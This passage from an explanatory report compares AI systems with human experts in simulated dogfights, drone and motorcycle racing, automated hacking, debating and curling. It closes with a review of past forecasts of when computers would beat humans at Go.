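Chen's *Chinese AI plays war games like a human* reports that the institute's later program, AlphaWar, still trailed the best human strategists in coordinating units and using weapons. Prophet is therefore unlikely to have surpassed them in 2017. The count leaves out all three results because the opponents' expertise and the number of separate series are unknown.

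### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The best-documented military contest was AlphaDogfight, run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. A dogfight is close-range combat between pilots who can see each other's aircraft. DARPA wanted to know whether AI could learn to dogfight before the agency began Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a larger programme that would move from simulation to real aircraft.

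DARPA chose eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. They ranged in size from Lockheed Martin, a huge defence contractor, to a four-person firm. Heron had about 30 employees.

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and organised the events. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, give this schedule:

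| Date | Event | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | First trial | APL's programs |
| January 2020 | Second trial | APL's programs |
| May 2020 | Online scrimmage | Other teams |
| 18 August 2020 | Final, day 1 | APL's programs |
| 19 August 2020 | Final, day 2 | Other teams |
| 20 August 2020 | Final, day 3 | Top four teams, then a human pilot |

DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) dates the first trial to October instead.

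APL's programs ranged from one that flew straight ahead to one that had learned through self-play. At first, the teams' agents struggled just to fly the aircraft. By January, the leading agents' moves resembled basic fighter manoeuvres.

In the semifinals, Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13–2 and Heron beat Aurora 17–2. Heron then beat Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final. Each match had 20 engagements, so the semifinals presumably included some draws.

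Heron's win may have depended on when the final was held. The pandemic delayed it from April to August. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, said that the company was well ahead in April but that its rivals then caught up. He wasn't sure it would have won in June or July.

### The simulator and the scoring cone

The simulator used JSBSim, open-source software that models the physics of flight, with a detailed model of the F-16 fighter. Fifty times per second, an agent could adjust the throttle and the surfaces that steer the aircraft. An engagement ended when one side's health reached zero, or in a draw after five minutes. An aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet, a limit called the hard deck, lost immediately.

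The simulated gun did damage without firing bullets, whenever the opponent was inside a cone extending from the aircraft's nose and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The cone had an aperture of 2 degrees, so the agent had to point within 1 degree of its target. At 1,000 feet, the cone was about 35 feet wide.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, by Lockheed Martin's team, gives the damage at a distance of d feet:

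damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500

At 2,500 feet, the damage rate is (3000 − 2500) / 2500 = 0.2 per second. At 1,000 feet, it is 0.8, four times as much. If an aircraft starts with a health of 1, destroying it takes 5 seconds of steady aim at 2,500 feet and 1.25 seconds at 1,000 feet.

The formula made head-on attacks very effective. Suppose two aircraft approach each other at a combined 1,250 feet per second, or about 850 miles per hour. The distance between them shrinks from 3,000 to 500 feet in two seconds, while the damage rate rises steadily from 0 to 1 point per second. The average rate is 0.5, so an agent with perfect aim does 1 point of damage, enough to destroy its opponent in one pass. The opponent can do the same, so the agent with slightly better aim wins.

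### Lockheed Martin's agent

Lockheed Martin called its agent PHANG-MAN. It had two levels, both of which used neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The lower level had three policies, each able to fly a whole dogfight in its own style:

- **Control zone:** Get behind the opponent and stay in a position from which it can't escape.
- **Aggressive shooter:** Attack from any direction and seek the most damaging shots, even at some risk.
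- **Conservative shooter:** Keep the opponent in the cone at any distance and avoid its shots equally at all distances.

Ten times per second, an upper-level policy selector chose which of the three policies should fly. The team first trained the three policies for up to a month each. It then froze them, so that the selector wouldn't have to adapt to changing policies, and trained the selector for up to a week.

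As OpenAI had done for Dota 2, the team added rewards for useful steps, such as pointing closer to the target, with advice from fighter pilots. For the shooters, the penalty for pointing θ degrees away from the target was:

penalty = (θ / 180)^(4/9)

The exponent encouraged precise aim by increasing the reward for correcting small errors. Reducing the error from 10 degrees to 1 degree cut the penalty from about 0.28 to about 0.10, whereas a penalty proportional to the angle would have fallen only from 0.056 to 0.006.

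The learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, also rewarded the agent for varying its choices, so it didn't settle on one tactic too early. PHANG-MAN played difficult opponents more often than easy ones, as agents did in AlphaStar's league.

In tests against three earlier Lockheed Martin agents, the final version won 191 of 300 engagements and lost 57. The first two-level version won 157 and lost 105, though the team changed several things between the two versions.

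Tiny rounding errors could change who won. The same network's outputs differed by about one part in a million between graphics chips, and the effects accumulated over thousands of steps. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places.

In the final, PHANG-MAN hit Heron's agent 7% more often but from farther away, so each hit did less damage. It also seemed to stop attacking within 800 feet. Under the damage formula, about 23% of the damage available in a head-on pass comes between 800 and 500 feet. The team suspects that the agent's training caused this. They had multiplied the aircraft's health by ten to give the agent more practice at shooting, which may have taught it to prepare for the next exchange even when it could have finished the fight.

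### Heron's agent

Heron published much less about its agent, Falco, so most details come from interviews. Falco used proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five. Heron had started with soft actor-critic but switched in about February or March 2020, when its results stopped improving. It trained Falco against a league of agents similar to AlphaStar's. Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the final, says the league had 102 agents with different rewards, networks and ways of controlling the aircraft.

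Falco's reward depended mainly on its distance from the target and how closely it pointed at the target. Heron didn't program the head-on attack. Darcey thinks it emerged because the agents became so good at ordinary manoeuvres that many of their fights ended in draws. Agents that started shooting on the first approach won more often, and Heron selected the winners.

Falco adjusted its controls about 10 times per second, compared with 50 for PHANG-MAN's low-level policies. Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, says the slower rate made its flight smoother. It also meant that Falco had to line up its path in advance to keep the target in the cone.

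Darcey gave Janes a different explanation: Heron used reinforcement learning for everything from flight control to tactics, while other contractors used expert systems, which follow hand-written rules. This can't explain Heron's win over Lockheed Martin, whose agent also used reinforcement learning for both flight control and tactics.

Aviation Week reports that Falco had the equivalent of 31 years of flying experience and trained on four billion dogfights. Both can't be right, because each dogfight would have lasted only a quarter of a second. Darcey told Overt Defense that the four billion were time steps, which he thought lasted a tenth of a second each. That gives less than 13 years, so either one of the figures is wrong or they cover different parts of the training.

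### Two 5–0 wins over human pilots

Falco's human opponent, call sign Banger, had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, an advanced course for experienced pilots. The match had five engagements at different altitudes, and neither side started in a better position.

Falco won all five engagements in about ten minutes. It usually shot Banger down as they first flew toward each other. In the fifth engagement, Banger avoided the early shots with hard turns and descended toward the hard deck, the minimum allowed altitude, but still lost. In earlier trials, Heron's agents had dropped below this limit in almost half of their defensive situations, but Heron had since trained Falco to stay above it.

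Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN, also beat a human pilot 5–0. The top four teams could each play a best-of-five match against a graduate of the same course. PHANG-MAN won with shots from head-on and from the side, and took advantage of the pilot's mistakes.

Most accounts leave this match out. DARPA's announcement describes only Heron's win. DeMay and colleagues also describe only that win in their account of the day, although they later write that the "top teams" beat expert pilots. Lockheed Martin's claim is still credible because Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, co-wrote the company's paper.

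The paper doesn't name the pilot, so he may also have been Banger. Even if he was, the two matches would count as separate series because the agents were different.

### The claim of superhuman performance

During the final, commentators Chris DeMay and Justin Mock described Falco's aim as superhuman. Lockheed Martin went further in its paper, claiming that its own agent could dogfight "at a level that exceeds human experts". The agents clearly aimed better than the pilot in this simulator, but it is much less certain that they were better at dogfighting.

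The agents knew the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft at every step, with no sensor noise, which real pilots never do. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the enemy's distance and closing speed, pointed toward the enemy when it was out of view, and flashed red when he was being hit. APL intended these aids to match the information the agents received, but Banger had to look at and interpret them, while the agents received everything as numbers. This report therefore counts the wins, with the same kind of note as for AlphaStar's in December 2018.

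Banger sat in an ordinary chair, so he didn't feel the forces that hard turns produce in a real aircraft. That probably helped him, because those forces are exhausting and can make a pilot black out.

The head-on attacks were harder to judge. Training rules bar pilots from passing within 500 feet of each other or taking gun shots at an angle of more than 135 degrees, which rules out head-on shots. Javorsek said that both aircraft routinely broke these limits in the match. The limits wouldn't apply in a real war, but Banger said they had shaped his habits and that the AI exploited his reluctance to fly so close.

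The scoring also made head-on attacks look safer than they would be in real combat. A win counted the same however badly damaged the winner was, and Falco finished many of its wins over PHANG-MAN with little health left. A real pilot would be much less willing to trade fire at close range for a slightly better chance of winning. The simulated gun hit instantly, while real bullets take time to reach a moving target, so a pilot has to aim ahead of it.

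Five engagements are too few to measure the gap in skill. An agent with a 55% chance of winning each one would win all five about 5% of the time. Banger was also learning during the match, which Falco was not allowed to do. Banger lasted longer in the fifth engagement, but he had no time to test whether his new tactics could work.

Lockheed Martin's 5–0 win makes a lucky streak less likely, but the other problems remain because both agents used the same simulator, perfect information and scoring.

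### The organisers' reply

Darcey agreed that Falco had a large advantage over Banger and that people had oversold the result. He said Heron had known it would receive perfect information, and that the aim was to show the technology deserved to be taken seriously.

Javorsek said that the agent had consistently beaten the pilot "in this limited environment". He wanted to earn fighter pilots' respect, because under ACE they would later be asked to trust AI with the flying while they handled the wider battle. Tim Grayson, who directed the DARPA office responsible, said they had picked dogfighting because it is a closed problem that AI can learn well. He thought machines were still far from making the broader decisions of a battle.

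By this standard, the trials succeeded. Banger said he couldn't honestly claim to distrust the AI's fine control, and he could imagine wanting an autonomous aircraft to take the risky head-on shot for him. Mock cautioned that the simulation was still far from real F-16 combat training, according to Aviation Today.

The reply supports the narrow claim that AI can out-aim an expert when it has perfect information. DeMay and colleagues conclude more broadly that AI agents could surpass human experts, though they acknowledge "some unrealistic characteristics". Supporting that conclusion would require a contest with realistic sensors and a more realistic gun, against pilots who had time to practise.

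### Flights in real aircraft

Heron planned to start with small drones two or three feet across, because it expected to crash some. Real flight adds wind, imperfect sensors and the risk of a crash, as developers of racing drones also found.

In 2023 the Air Force and DARPA tested AI in dogfights between the X-62A, a modified F-16, and an ordinary F-16 with a human pilot. The X-62A carried safety pilots who could take over. Neither organisation published a winner. Dogfighting was the main test but not the final goal, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said the team chose dogfighting as a starting point for testing AI in the air.

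In 2024 Frank Kendall, then the US Air Force secretary, rode in the X-62A during a mock dogfight against a human pilot and described the contest as "roughly an even fight". This was his impression of his own service's programme, and there is no score to check it against. Still, a roughly even fight is a much more modest result than 5–0. The difference may be partly because the AI no longer had the simulator's advantages, but the AI systems and the pilots may also have differed.

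DARPA (2026) announced in July that AI was flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control. DARPA reported no opponent or score. The flights test equipment for a new programme on combat beyond visual range with several aircraft, the kind of fight ALPHA faced in simulation. James Valpiani, the general managing the programme, said many hard questions remained about how well AI would perform in such combat and whether people could trust it.

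### The air-combat and wargame series

Scores in the table list the AI's wins first. The table excludes the real flights because they took place after 2020 and have no published results.

| Date | Contest | AI system | Opponent | Score | Series won by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Air combat beyond visual range | ALPHA | Gene Lee | Not published | Not counted |
| September 2017 | Wargame | Prophet 1.0 | Human teams | 7–1 | Not counted |
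| December 2017 | Wargame | Prophet 1.0 | Human teams | 3–1 | Not counted |
| April 2018 | Wargame | Xiao Yi | Players from two institutions | 6–2 | Not counted |
| August 2020 | Dogfight | Heron's Falco | Banger | 5–0 | 1 of 1 |
| August 2020 | Dogfight | Lockheed Martin's PHANG-MAN | Weapons-course graduate | 5–0 | 1 of 1 |

AI won every contest in the table, including those not counted. This may partly reflect which results became public, because military organisations have little reason to announce a defeat.

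## Racing, hacking, debating and curling against human experts

Lists of AI victories usually leave out drone racing, motorcycling, hacking and debating. AI systems competed against experts in all four between 2016 and 2019 and lost almost every time, though a curling robot did better.

### JPL's drone race

In drone racing, a human pilot steers a small four-propeller aircraft through a series of gates while watching live video from it in a headset. An autonomous drone navigates without a pilot. At the first competition for autonomous drones in 2016, the winner passed 10 of 26 gates in 86 seconds, according to the survey *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023).

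On 12 October 2017, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) raced three autonomous drones against Ken Loo, a professional pilot, on a twisting course in a warehouse. JPL's *Drone Race* (2017) reports that Loo averaged 11.1 seconds per official lap and the drones averaged 13.9 seconds, about 25% longer.

The drones tracked their position with two cameras, one facing forward and one down, and JPL matched this position with a stored map. At high speed the images blurred, and the drones sometimes lost track of their surroundings. They could reach 80 mph in a straight line but only 30 or 40 mph on the course.

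Loo's lap times were similar to the drones' at first, but he improved over dozens of laps while they kept flying the same line. Unlike the drones, he got tired, so a much longer race might have been closer.

### The 2019 AlphaPilot final

Lockheed Martin and the Drone Racing League ran a much larger contest in 2019, with a prize of $1 million. More than 400 teams entered, and *AlphaPilot* (2020), a paper by the runners-up, says nine were selected to race. Every team used the same model of drone, so only the software differed. MAVLab, from Delft University of Technology, won and then faced Gabriel Kocher, one of the league's best human pilots.

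De Wagter, Sheth and colleagues (2021), in *The Artificial Intelligence behind the winning entry*, describe how MAVLab's drone turned images into movement:

1. A camera took 60 images per second, and a neural network marked the pixels that belonged to gates.
2. The program located the corners of the next gate and checked them against where it expected them to be.
3. It knew the gate's real size and approximate location, so it could calculate the drone's position from where the corners appeared in the image.
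4. It combined these estimates with a prediction of the drone's movement, based on its accelerometer and a simple model of air resistance.
5. A controller compared the estimated position with the next gate and told the drone how far to tilt and how much thrust to use.

The first three steps took about 17 milliseconds. Even at its top speed of 9.2 metres per second, the drone moved only about 16 centimetres in that time, so slow computing was not the main problem.

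The drone lost more time to uncertainty about its position. The program set a target speed of 7.5 metres per second when the drone was far from a gate, then slowed it to 5.5 to line up. It sped the drone up again once it predicted that the drone would pass within 80 centimetres of the gate's centre.

The drone was also underpowered, with a maximum thrust of about 1.4 times its weight. A drone tilted at θ degrees needs thrust equal to its weight divided by cos θ to hold its altitude. At 45 degrees, this is 1.41 times its weight, so tilting any further would have made the drone sink. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports that racing drones exert forces of five times their weight or more. If Kocher flew an ordinary racing drone, some of his lead came from the hardware.

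MAVLab's drone took 12 seconds to fly the 74-metre course. CNET's *A human defeated the top computer-piloted drone* gives 11 seconds for the drone and 6 for Kocher. His average speed was therefore about 12 metres per second, faster than the AI drone's top speed. In another of their three heats, the AI drone hit the first gate because its starting position had changed by more than half the distance to that gate.

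MAVLab had little practice. The team tuned its controller using 60 test flights of 5 to 15 seconds each, a total of 5 to 15 minutes in the air. Other people flew these tests on a smaller track and sent back the data. The team also had an hour of testing the day before each race. The simulator arrived only a few weeks before the first race and didn't match the real drone well, so MAVLab ruled out reinforcement learning for the controller. At that first race, MAVLab's drone didn't pass a single gate because the show lighting was so different from the test conditions.

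### Swift and the Abu Dhabi races

Before the 2019 season, the league's chief technology officer, Ryan Gury, bet that AI would beat human pilots in 2023. It did so in 2022, when Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich and Intel, won more races than it lost against each of three human champions.

| Opponent | Title | Swift's wins | Swift's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 2019 Drone Racing League champion | 5 | 4 |
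| Thomas Bitmatta | Two-time MultiGP world cup champion | 4 | 3 |
| Marvin Schaepper | Three-time Swiss champion | 6 | 3 |

Swift won 15 of 25 races, which is weak evidence that it was more likely to win a race, since it would win at least that many about 21% of the time if the two sides were equally strong. The evidence that Swift was faster is stronger. It set the fastest race time by half a second, and only two of its ten losses came from being slower. The other eight came from collisions, four with gates and four with the opponent.

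Swift learned to race through extensive reinforcement learning in a simulator. The researchers then did a small amount of real flying around the track while external cameras recorded the drone's exact position. They measured the errors in the drone's own estimates and in the simulated physics, added those errors to the simulator to make its training more useful, and trained Swift further.

During races, Swift used only its onboard sensors and computer. Its latency was 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, but its camera took a quarter as many images per second as theirs. It depended on the track looking much as it had during training.

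The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League set a harder test in April 2025. Each drone had a single camera, and the organisers banned external tracking at every stage, including preparation. MAVLab returned with MonoRace, a system also trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The team randomly varied the simulated drone's properties, most of them by 40% or more, instead of measuring one drone's errors precisely, so that the controller would work on drones that differed from the model. After a crash, the program could recalibrate its camera by comparing where gates appeared in flight images with where they should have been.

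The AI drone MonoRace beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists no finishing times for the champions in those races, or for MonoRace in the final, so the winning margins are unclear. MonoRace's best time was 16.56 seconds, while the best human time in the tournament was 19.14. Two other AI teams lost to humans in the first round, so AI drones won three of their five races against humans.

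Bahnam and colleagues describe using a map of the gates to estimate the MonoRace drone's position, so Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* is wrong or at least misleading when it says that MonoRace had no preloaded map of the course.

In the next contest, in January 2026, the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute 5–4. Dajani (2026) reports in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, an account published by the institute, that the AI drone clipped a gate in the deciding race and couldn't recover. Kim had also crashed during the match but carried on. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said that unfamiliar lighting and disturbances from a nearby drone could also make an AI drone lose control.

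The top AI drones and human pilots seem about evenly matched in head-to-head races. The AI drones' main weakness used to be speed, but now it is how they respond when something goes wrong.

### Motobot against Valentino Rossi

In 2015, Yamaha and the research institute SRI International began developing Motobot, a humanoid robot that rides a motorcycle. According to The Drive, the first version was meant to reach 100 km/h, complete a slalom course and turn a corner. The second version had to reach 200 km/h and then challenge Valentino Rossi, a seven-time champion in MotoGP, the top class of motorcycle racing.

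Rossi and Motobot rode the same two-mile track in California. *Valentino Rossi Smokes Motobot at Thunderhill* (Scaysbrook, 2017) reports lap times of 85.740 seconds for Rossi and 117.504 seconds, or 37% longer, for Motobot. Rossi averaged about 84 mph and Motobot about 61.

Bennetts' *Valentino Rossi outrides MOTOBOT automated motorcycle* (2017) reports that Rossi and Motobot rode the same model, and Motobot had already exceeded 200 km/h, so the motorcycle doesn't explain the loss. Motobot probably lost most of its time braking and cornering, where a rider has to judge how much grip the tyres have left. A program can learn such limits in a simulator by crashing thousands of times, but that many crashes would destroy a real motorcycle.

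### Mayhem at DEF CON

DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven computer systems played capture the flag, a hacking contest, without human help. Each had to find hidden flaws in unfamiliar programs, prove it could exploit them and patch its own copies. The final had 96 rounds and lasted just over nine hours, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*.

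Leading systems combined two ways of finding flaws:

- **Fuzzing** runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes.
- **Symbolic execution** treats the input as an unknown, like x in an equation, and calculates which value would make the program reach a particular point.

Suppose a program crashes only if a 32-bit number in its input has one exact value. A random guess has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of finding it, but symbolic execution can solve for the number directly. However, symbolic execution can't check large programs completely, because the number of possible paths through a program grows too quickly. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no decisions has more than a billion paths.

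Once a system had found a flaw, it could patch the program by adding a check, such as one that rejects an input too long for the memory set aside for it. Patches lost points if they stopped the program from working properly or slowed it down too much.

Mayhem, from the company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. DEF CON, a hacker convention, then invited it to play against 14 of the world's best human teams for about 48 hours. According to slides from Tufts University, the organisers adopted the machine contest's simplified software so that Mayhem could take part, which should have helped it.

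Mayhem finished last. It scored 72,047 points to the winning team PPP's 113,555, according to a talk at the 2017 ISSISP summer school on software security. The team in 14th place scored 73,368, less than 2% more than Mayhem. Mayhem was ahead of some human teams at times during the contest.

According to the same talk, the challenge's machines could find and patch famous flaws, such as Heartbleed, in under five minutes, but they missed many others. A human expert can look for flaws by working out what a program is supposed to do, an understanding that fuzzing and symbolic execution don't require.

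AI has since placed much higher in hacking contests. In 2025, Palisade Research ran AI tracks at two public capture-the-flag contests. AI teams placed in the top 5% of about 400 teams in one and the top 10% of about 8,000 in the other. Both contests were open to amateurs, so the results don't show that AI could have won at DEF CON. However, models have improved considerably since those contests.

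### Project Debater

IBM's Project Debater debated Harish Natarajan, a former European champion and world championship finalist, in San Francisco on 11 February 2019. The machine argued for the motion "we should subsidize preschool". MPR News (2019) reports that each side learned the motion 15 minutes beforehand. Project Debater drew its arguments from 400 million articles and had to respond to Natarajan's speeches.

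The audience voted before and after the debate, and the winner was whoever moved more people to their side (Synced, 2019). Natarajan won, with support for the motion falling from 79% to 62% and opposition rising from 13% to 30%.

On the day of the debate, VentureBeat (2019) reported an apparent draw, with 17% of the audience changing their minds in each direction. It almost certainly counted the same swing twice, because support fell by 17 points and opposition rose by 17. Fortune (2019) later called the defeat narrow, but a 17-point swing is large.

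But the voting rule favoured Natarajan. Project Debater already had 79% of the audience on its side, so it could gain at most 21 points, while Natarajan could gain up to 87. A speaker defending a popular position can lose such a vote even after giving the better speech.

On a separate question, however, more than half of the audience said that Project Debater had better enriched their knowledge, compared with about 20% for Natarajan. According to Government Technology, the project's lead investigator, Noam Slonim, told the audience that Project Debater's rhetorical skills weren't yet at Natarajan's level. The system seems to have been better at informing people than at persuading them.

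Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans* says that Project Debater won one debate in 2018 and almost tied another. The count excludes both debates because the article gives neither the votes nor the opponents' qualifications. It includes the February 2019 debate as a defeat, although debating is a borderline case of a narrow contest. That November, the system assisted two teams of human debaters at Cambridge instead of competing against them.

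### Curly

In curling, players slide heavy stones along ice toward a target. The ice changes during a match, so the same throw can give different results. *An adaptive deep reinforcement learning framework* (2020) reports that a robot called Curly won three of four official matches against expert South Korean teams. Its opponents were top-ranked women's teams and the reserve squad of the national wheelchair team.

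Curly used one program to plan which shot to play and a network, trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, to work out how to throw it. A match leaves no time to retrain the network for the real ice, so the developers trained it to use previous throws to correct the next one. If stones kept stopping short, for example, it could throw harder. Microsoft says this worked much better than simply using a network trained in the simulator.

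Scientific American's *Watch a Robot AI Beat World-Class Curling Competitors* notes that nobody used brooms in the matches. Curlers usually sweep the ice in front of a moving stone to change its path and distance, so the women's teams played without a skill they would normally rely on. The record is also short, so luck could easily explain it, as with Prophet's 3–1 wargame win.

### The series outside games and air combat

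| Date | Contest | AI system | Opponent | Result, AI first | Series won by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Hacking | Mayhem | 14 human teams | 15th of 15 | 0 of 1 |
| October 2017 | Drone racing | JPL's drones | Ken Loo | 13.9 s to 11.1 s | 0 of 1 |
| 2017 | Motorcycling | Motobot | Valentino Rossi | 117.5 s to 85.7 s | 0 of 1 |
| February 2019 | Debating | Project Debater | Harish Natarajan | Lost the audience vote | 0 of 1 |
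| 2019 | Drone racing | MAVLab's drone | Gabriel Kocher | 12 s to 6 s | 0 of 1 |
| By 2020 | Curling | Curly | Expert South Korean teams | 3–1 in matches | 3 of 4 |

AI won three of these nine series. Mayhem's defeat counts once because all 15 teams played in the same game. Counting it separately against each human team would add 13 defeats. Curly's matches count separately because the published summary doesn't show how they were divided among the opposing teams. The count excludes the later drone races, which took place after 2020.

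### Did sensing and practice make the difference?

These systems may have lost because they had to sense the real world and had little chance to practise in it. AlphaGo was always given the exact board position and could play millions of games against itself. MAVLab's 2019 drone had to estimate its location from blurred images and had only a few minutes of test flights.

Swift's success suggests that practice mattered. It still had to estimate its position from onboard sensors, and its camera took half as many images per second as MAVLab's had in 2019. But it could practise at length in a simulator that reproduced its real-world errors. Swift's drone also matched its opponents' in weight and propulsion, so better practice may not explain the whole improvement.

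Curly shows that physical contests weren't always too hard for AI, even in 2020. But curling is much slower than drone racing, so Curly could see where each stone stopped before choosing the next throw, while a drone that misjudges a gate may crash before it can correct its course.

Hacking doesn't fit the explanation. Mayhem finished behind every human team, even though it worked entirely in software, didn't have to deal with blurred images or worn tyres, and could run each program as often as time allowed.

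Debating fits the pattern only if "practice data" means practice attempts that a program can score, rather than any available text. Project Debater could draw on 400 million articles, but no program could reliably score a practice speech as a human audience would. In Go or Dota 2, a program can determine the winner and immediately start another game.

A better explanation is that AI did well when it could repeat nearly the same contest many times with an automatic score. This explains the debating result and partly explains the hacking result, where scoring was automatic but every program was new. But AI could still lose after plentiful practice, as OpenAI Five did at The International. The explanation was also revised in hindsight to fit a handful of known results.

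The AI defeats may also have come early in each field's development. Go programs lost to professionals for decades before AlphaGo, and autonomous drones went from slowly passing 10 gates in 2016 to beating champions in 2022.

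## Forecasts for Go and for individual matches

Forecasters have tried to predict both the year in which machines will beat the best human players and the winner of a match that a developer has already announced. A forecast of the year has to allow for programs that nobody has written yet, while a forecast of a match concerns one program, one opponent and a fixed date. The developer's willingness to play the match is also evidence about who will win.

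### When would machines win at Go?

Some early forecasts for chess were far too optimistic. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would surpass humans at chess within ten years, but it took 40. Most forecasters were too pessimistic about Go. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go. Deccan Herald repeated his remark in an article on Lee Sedol's defeat.

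David Levy, a former Scottish chess champion, correctly picked 1997 as the year a program would first beat the world chess champion in a match. His forecast for Go was about 2035. In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, he admits he was wrong and says he hadn't considered that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, would decide to work on Go.

A show of hands in June 2012 is often used as evidence that experts were badly wrong about Go. It took place at the Association for Computing Machinery's celebration of the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, which some 33 winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, were due to attend. A moderator asked the audience how long computers would take to win at Go, counting down from 90 years in steps of ten. Only one person chose less than ten years, and people laughed. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui a little over three years later.

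People who later watched the recording raised several objections:

- "Ten years" could mean "within ten years" or "about ten years from now". Someone who expected a win in eight years might have raised a hand at "ten" and lowered it at "less than ten".
- Many people never raised a hand at all.
- Counting down from a high number tends to push answers upward.
- Ken Thompson, a computer-chess pioneer on the panel, had just told the audience that almost everyone at a chess event around 1980 had been too optimistic. His own forecast for chess had been 2011, which was 14 years too late.

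These objections make it impossible to work out a typical forecast from the show of hands. But it is still striking that only one person in such an audience was willing to say less than ten years.

People who followed Go programs closely tended to expect a win sooner. In *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, a June 2011 forum thread, one player noted that Zen had climbed from 1 dan to 5 dan in about two years and guessed that better-than-human play was maybe ten years away. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, also said "maybe ten years" in 2014, but added that he didn't like to make predictions. That July, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto wrote in *Go-bot, Go* (2014) that programs would "eventually" match the best humans, but gave no date.

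| Made | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Piet Hut | Beating humans | About 2097 or later |
| From the 1990s | David Levy | World-champion level | About 2035 |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita | Superhuman play | 2015 |
| 2011 | Forum user | Better-than-human play | About 2021 |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom | Winning without a handicap | About 2024 |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom | Beating the world champion | About 2024 |
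| 2015 | Michael Bowling | Superhuman play | 2020 at the latest |

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in 2015, Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie in 2017. Bowling's forecast was right whichever match is used as the test, and Yamashita's was off by at most two years. Everyone else's forecast in the table was at least four years too late.

The table lists remarks that people happened to record, so it doesn't show what most experts thought. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published the day before Lee's match, Brundage (2016) says that nobody had rigorously surveyed experts about Go. He thinks the popular claim that experts expected Go to take another decade is arguably based on cherry-picked opinions. He and others had publicly called Coulom too pessimistic well before DeepMind announced its win.

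### Extrapolating one rank a year

Programs had been improving by about one rank a year, and one amateur rank is worth roughly one handicap stone. A simple forecast is therefore:

year of parity = starting year + gap in stones / stones gained per year

In March 2012 the Go program Zen beat one of the world's leading professionals after receiving a four-stone head start. If Zen was four stones weaker and gained one stone a year, it would have caught up in 2016.

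Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, used the same rate but got a much later date. He put Zen at 6 dan in 2012, noted that programs were gaining about 1 dan a year, and concluded that they might beat the world champion in about a decade. He doesn't show the calculation, but one way to get ten years is to count each remaining rank as a year of progress, with one year to reach 7 dan, the top amateur rank, and nine for the professional ranks. This would greatly overstate the gap, because professional ranks are much closer together than amateur ones.

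| Starting point | Assumed gap | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Zen in 2012, from its four-stone win | 4 stones | 2016 |
| Zen in 2012, rated 5 dan | 5 stones | 2017 |
| Zen in 2012, counting every rank from 6 dan | 10 steps | 2022 |
| Crazy Stone in 2014, from its four-stone win | 4 stones | 2018 |

The last row allows for a slowdown. Zen had gained four ranks in about two years, and one player wrote in *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012) that taking even two years to gain the next rank would be a major slowdown. In 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues reported that progress had slowed. The best result they cited on a full-size board was a win by Crazy Stone with the same four-stone handicap.

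An error of one or two stones in the gap moves the forecast by one or two years. Even so, three of the four calculations give dates between 2016 and 2018, much closer to the actual date than most of the experts' guesses.

Brundage argues that forecasts based on trends generally beat intuition, and he cites Yamashita's Go forecast as an example. Hearn's Go forecast is a counterexample. In *How long until a computer beats a pro*, a post to a mailing list for Go programmers, he extrapolated 32 years, although ten seemed intuitively reasonable to him, and his intuition was more accurate. He had assumed that the programs' search methods wouldn't improve, and he thought dropping that assumption might shorten the forecast by only about a decade. Yamashita extrapolated the programs' actual strength, which reflected better methods as well as faster computers.

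### Was AlphaGo a jump?

Many people who knew the field were astonished by AlphaGo, which is odd if it arrived roughly when the trend predicted. Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, called the win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". David Fotland, who had written a leading Go program, told Scientific American that the leap was "completely unexpected and unprecedented". Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) reports that the program won games against its rivals even after giving them four free moves. At an improvement rate of one stone, or free move, a year, that is about four years of progress.

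Brundage thought that much of this lead came from resources:

- **Hardware:** With 48 processors and one graphics chip, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. Its largest version had 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. Brundage found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 processors.
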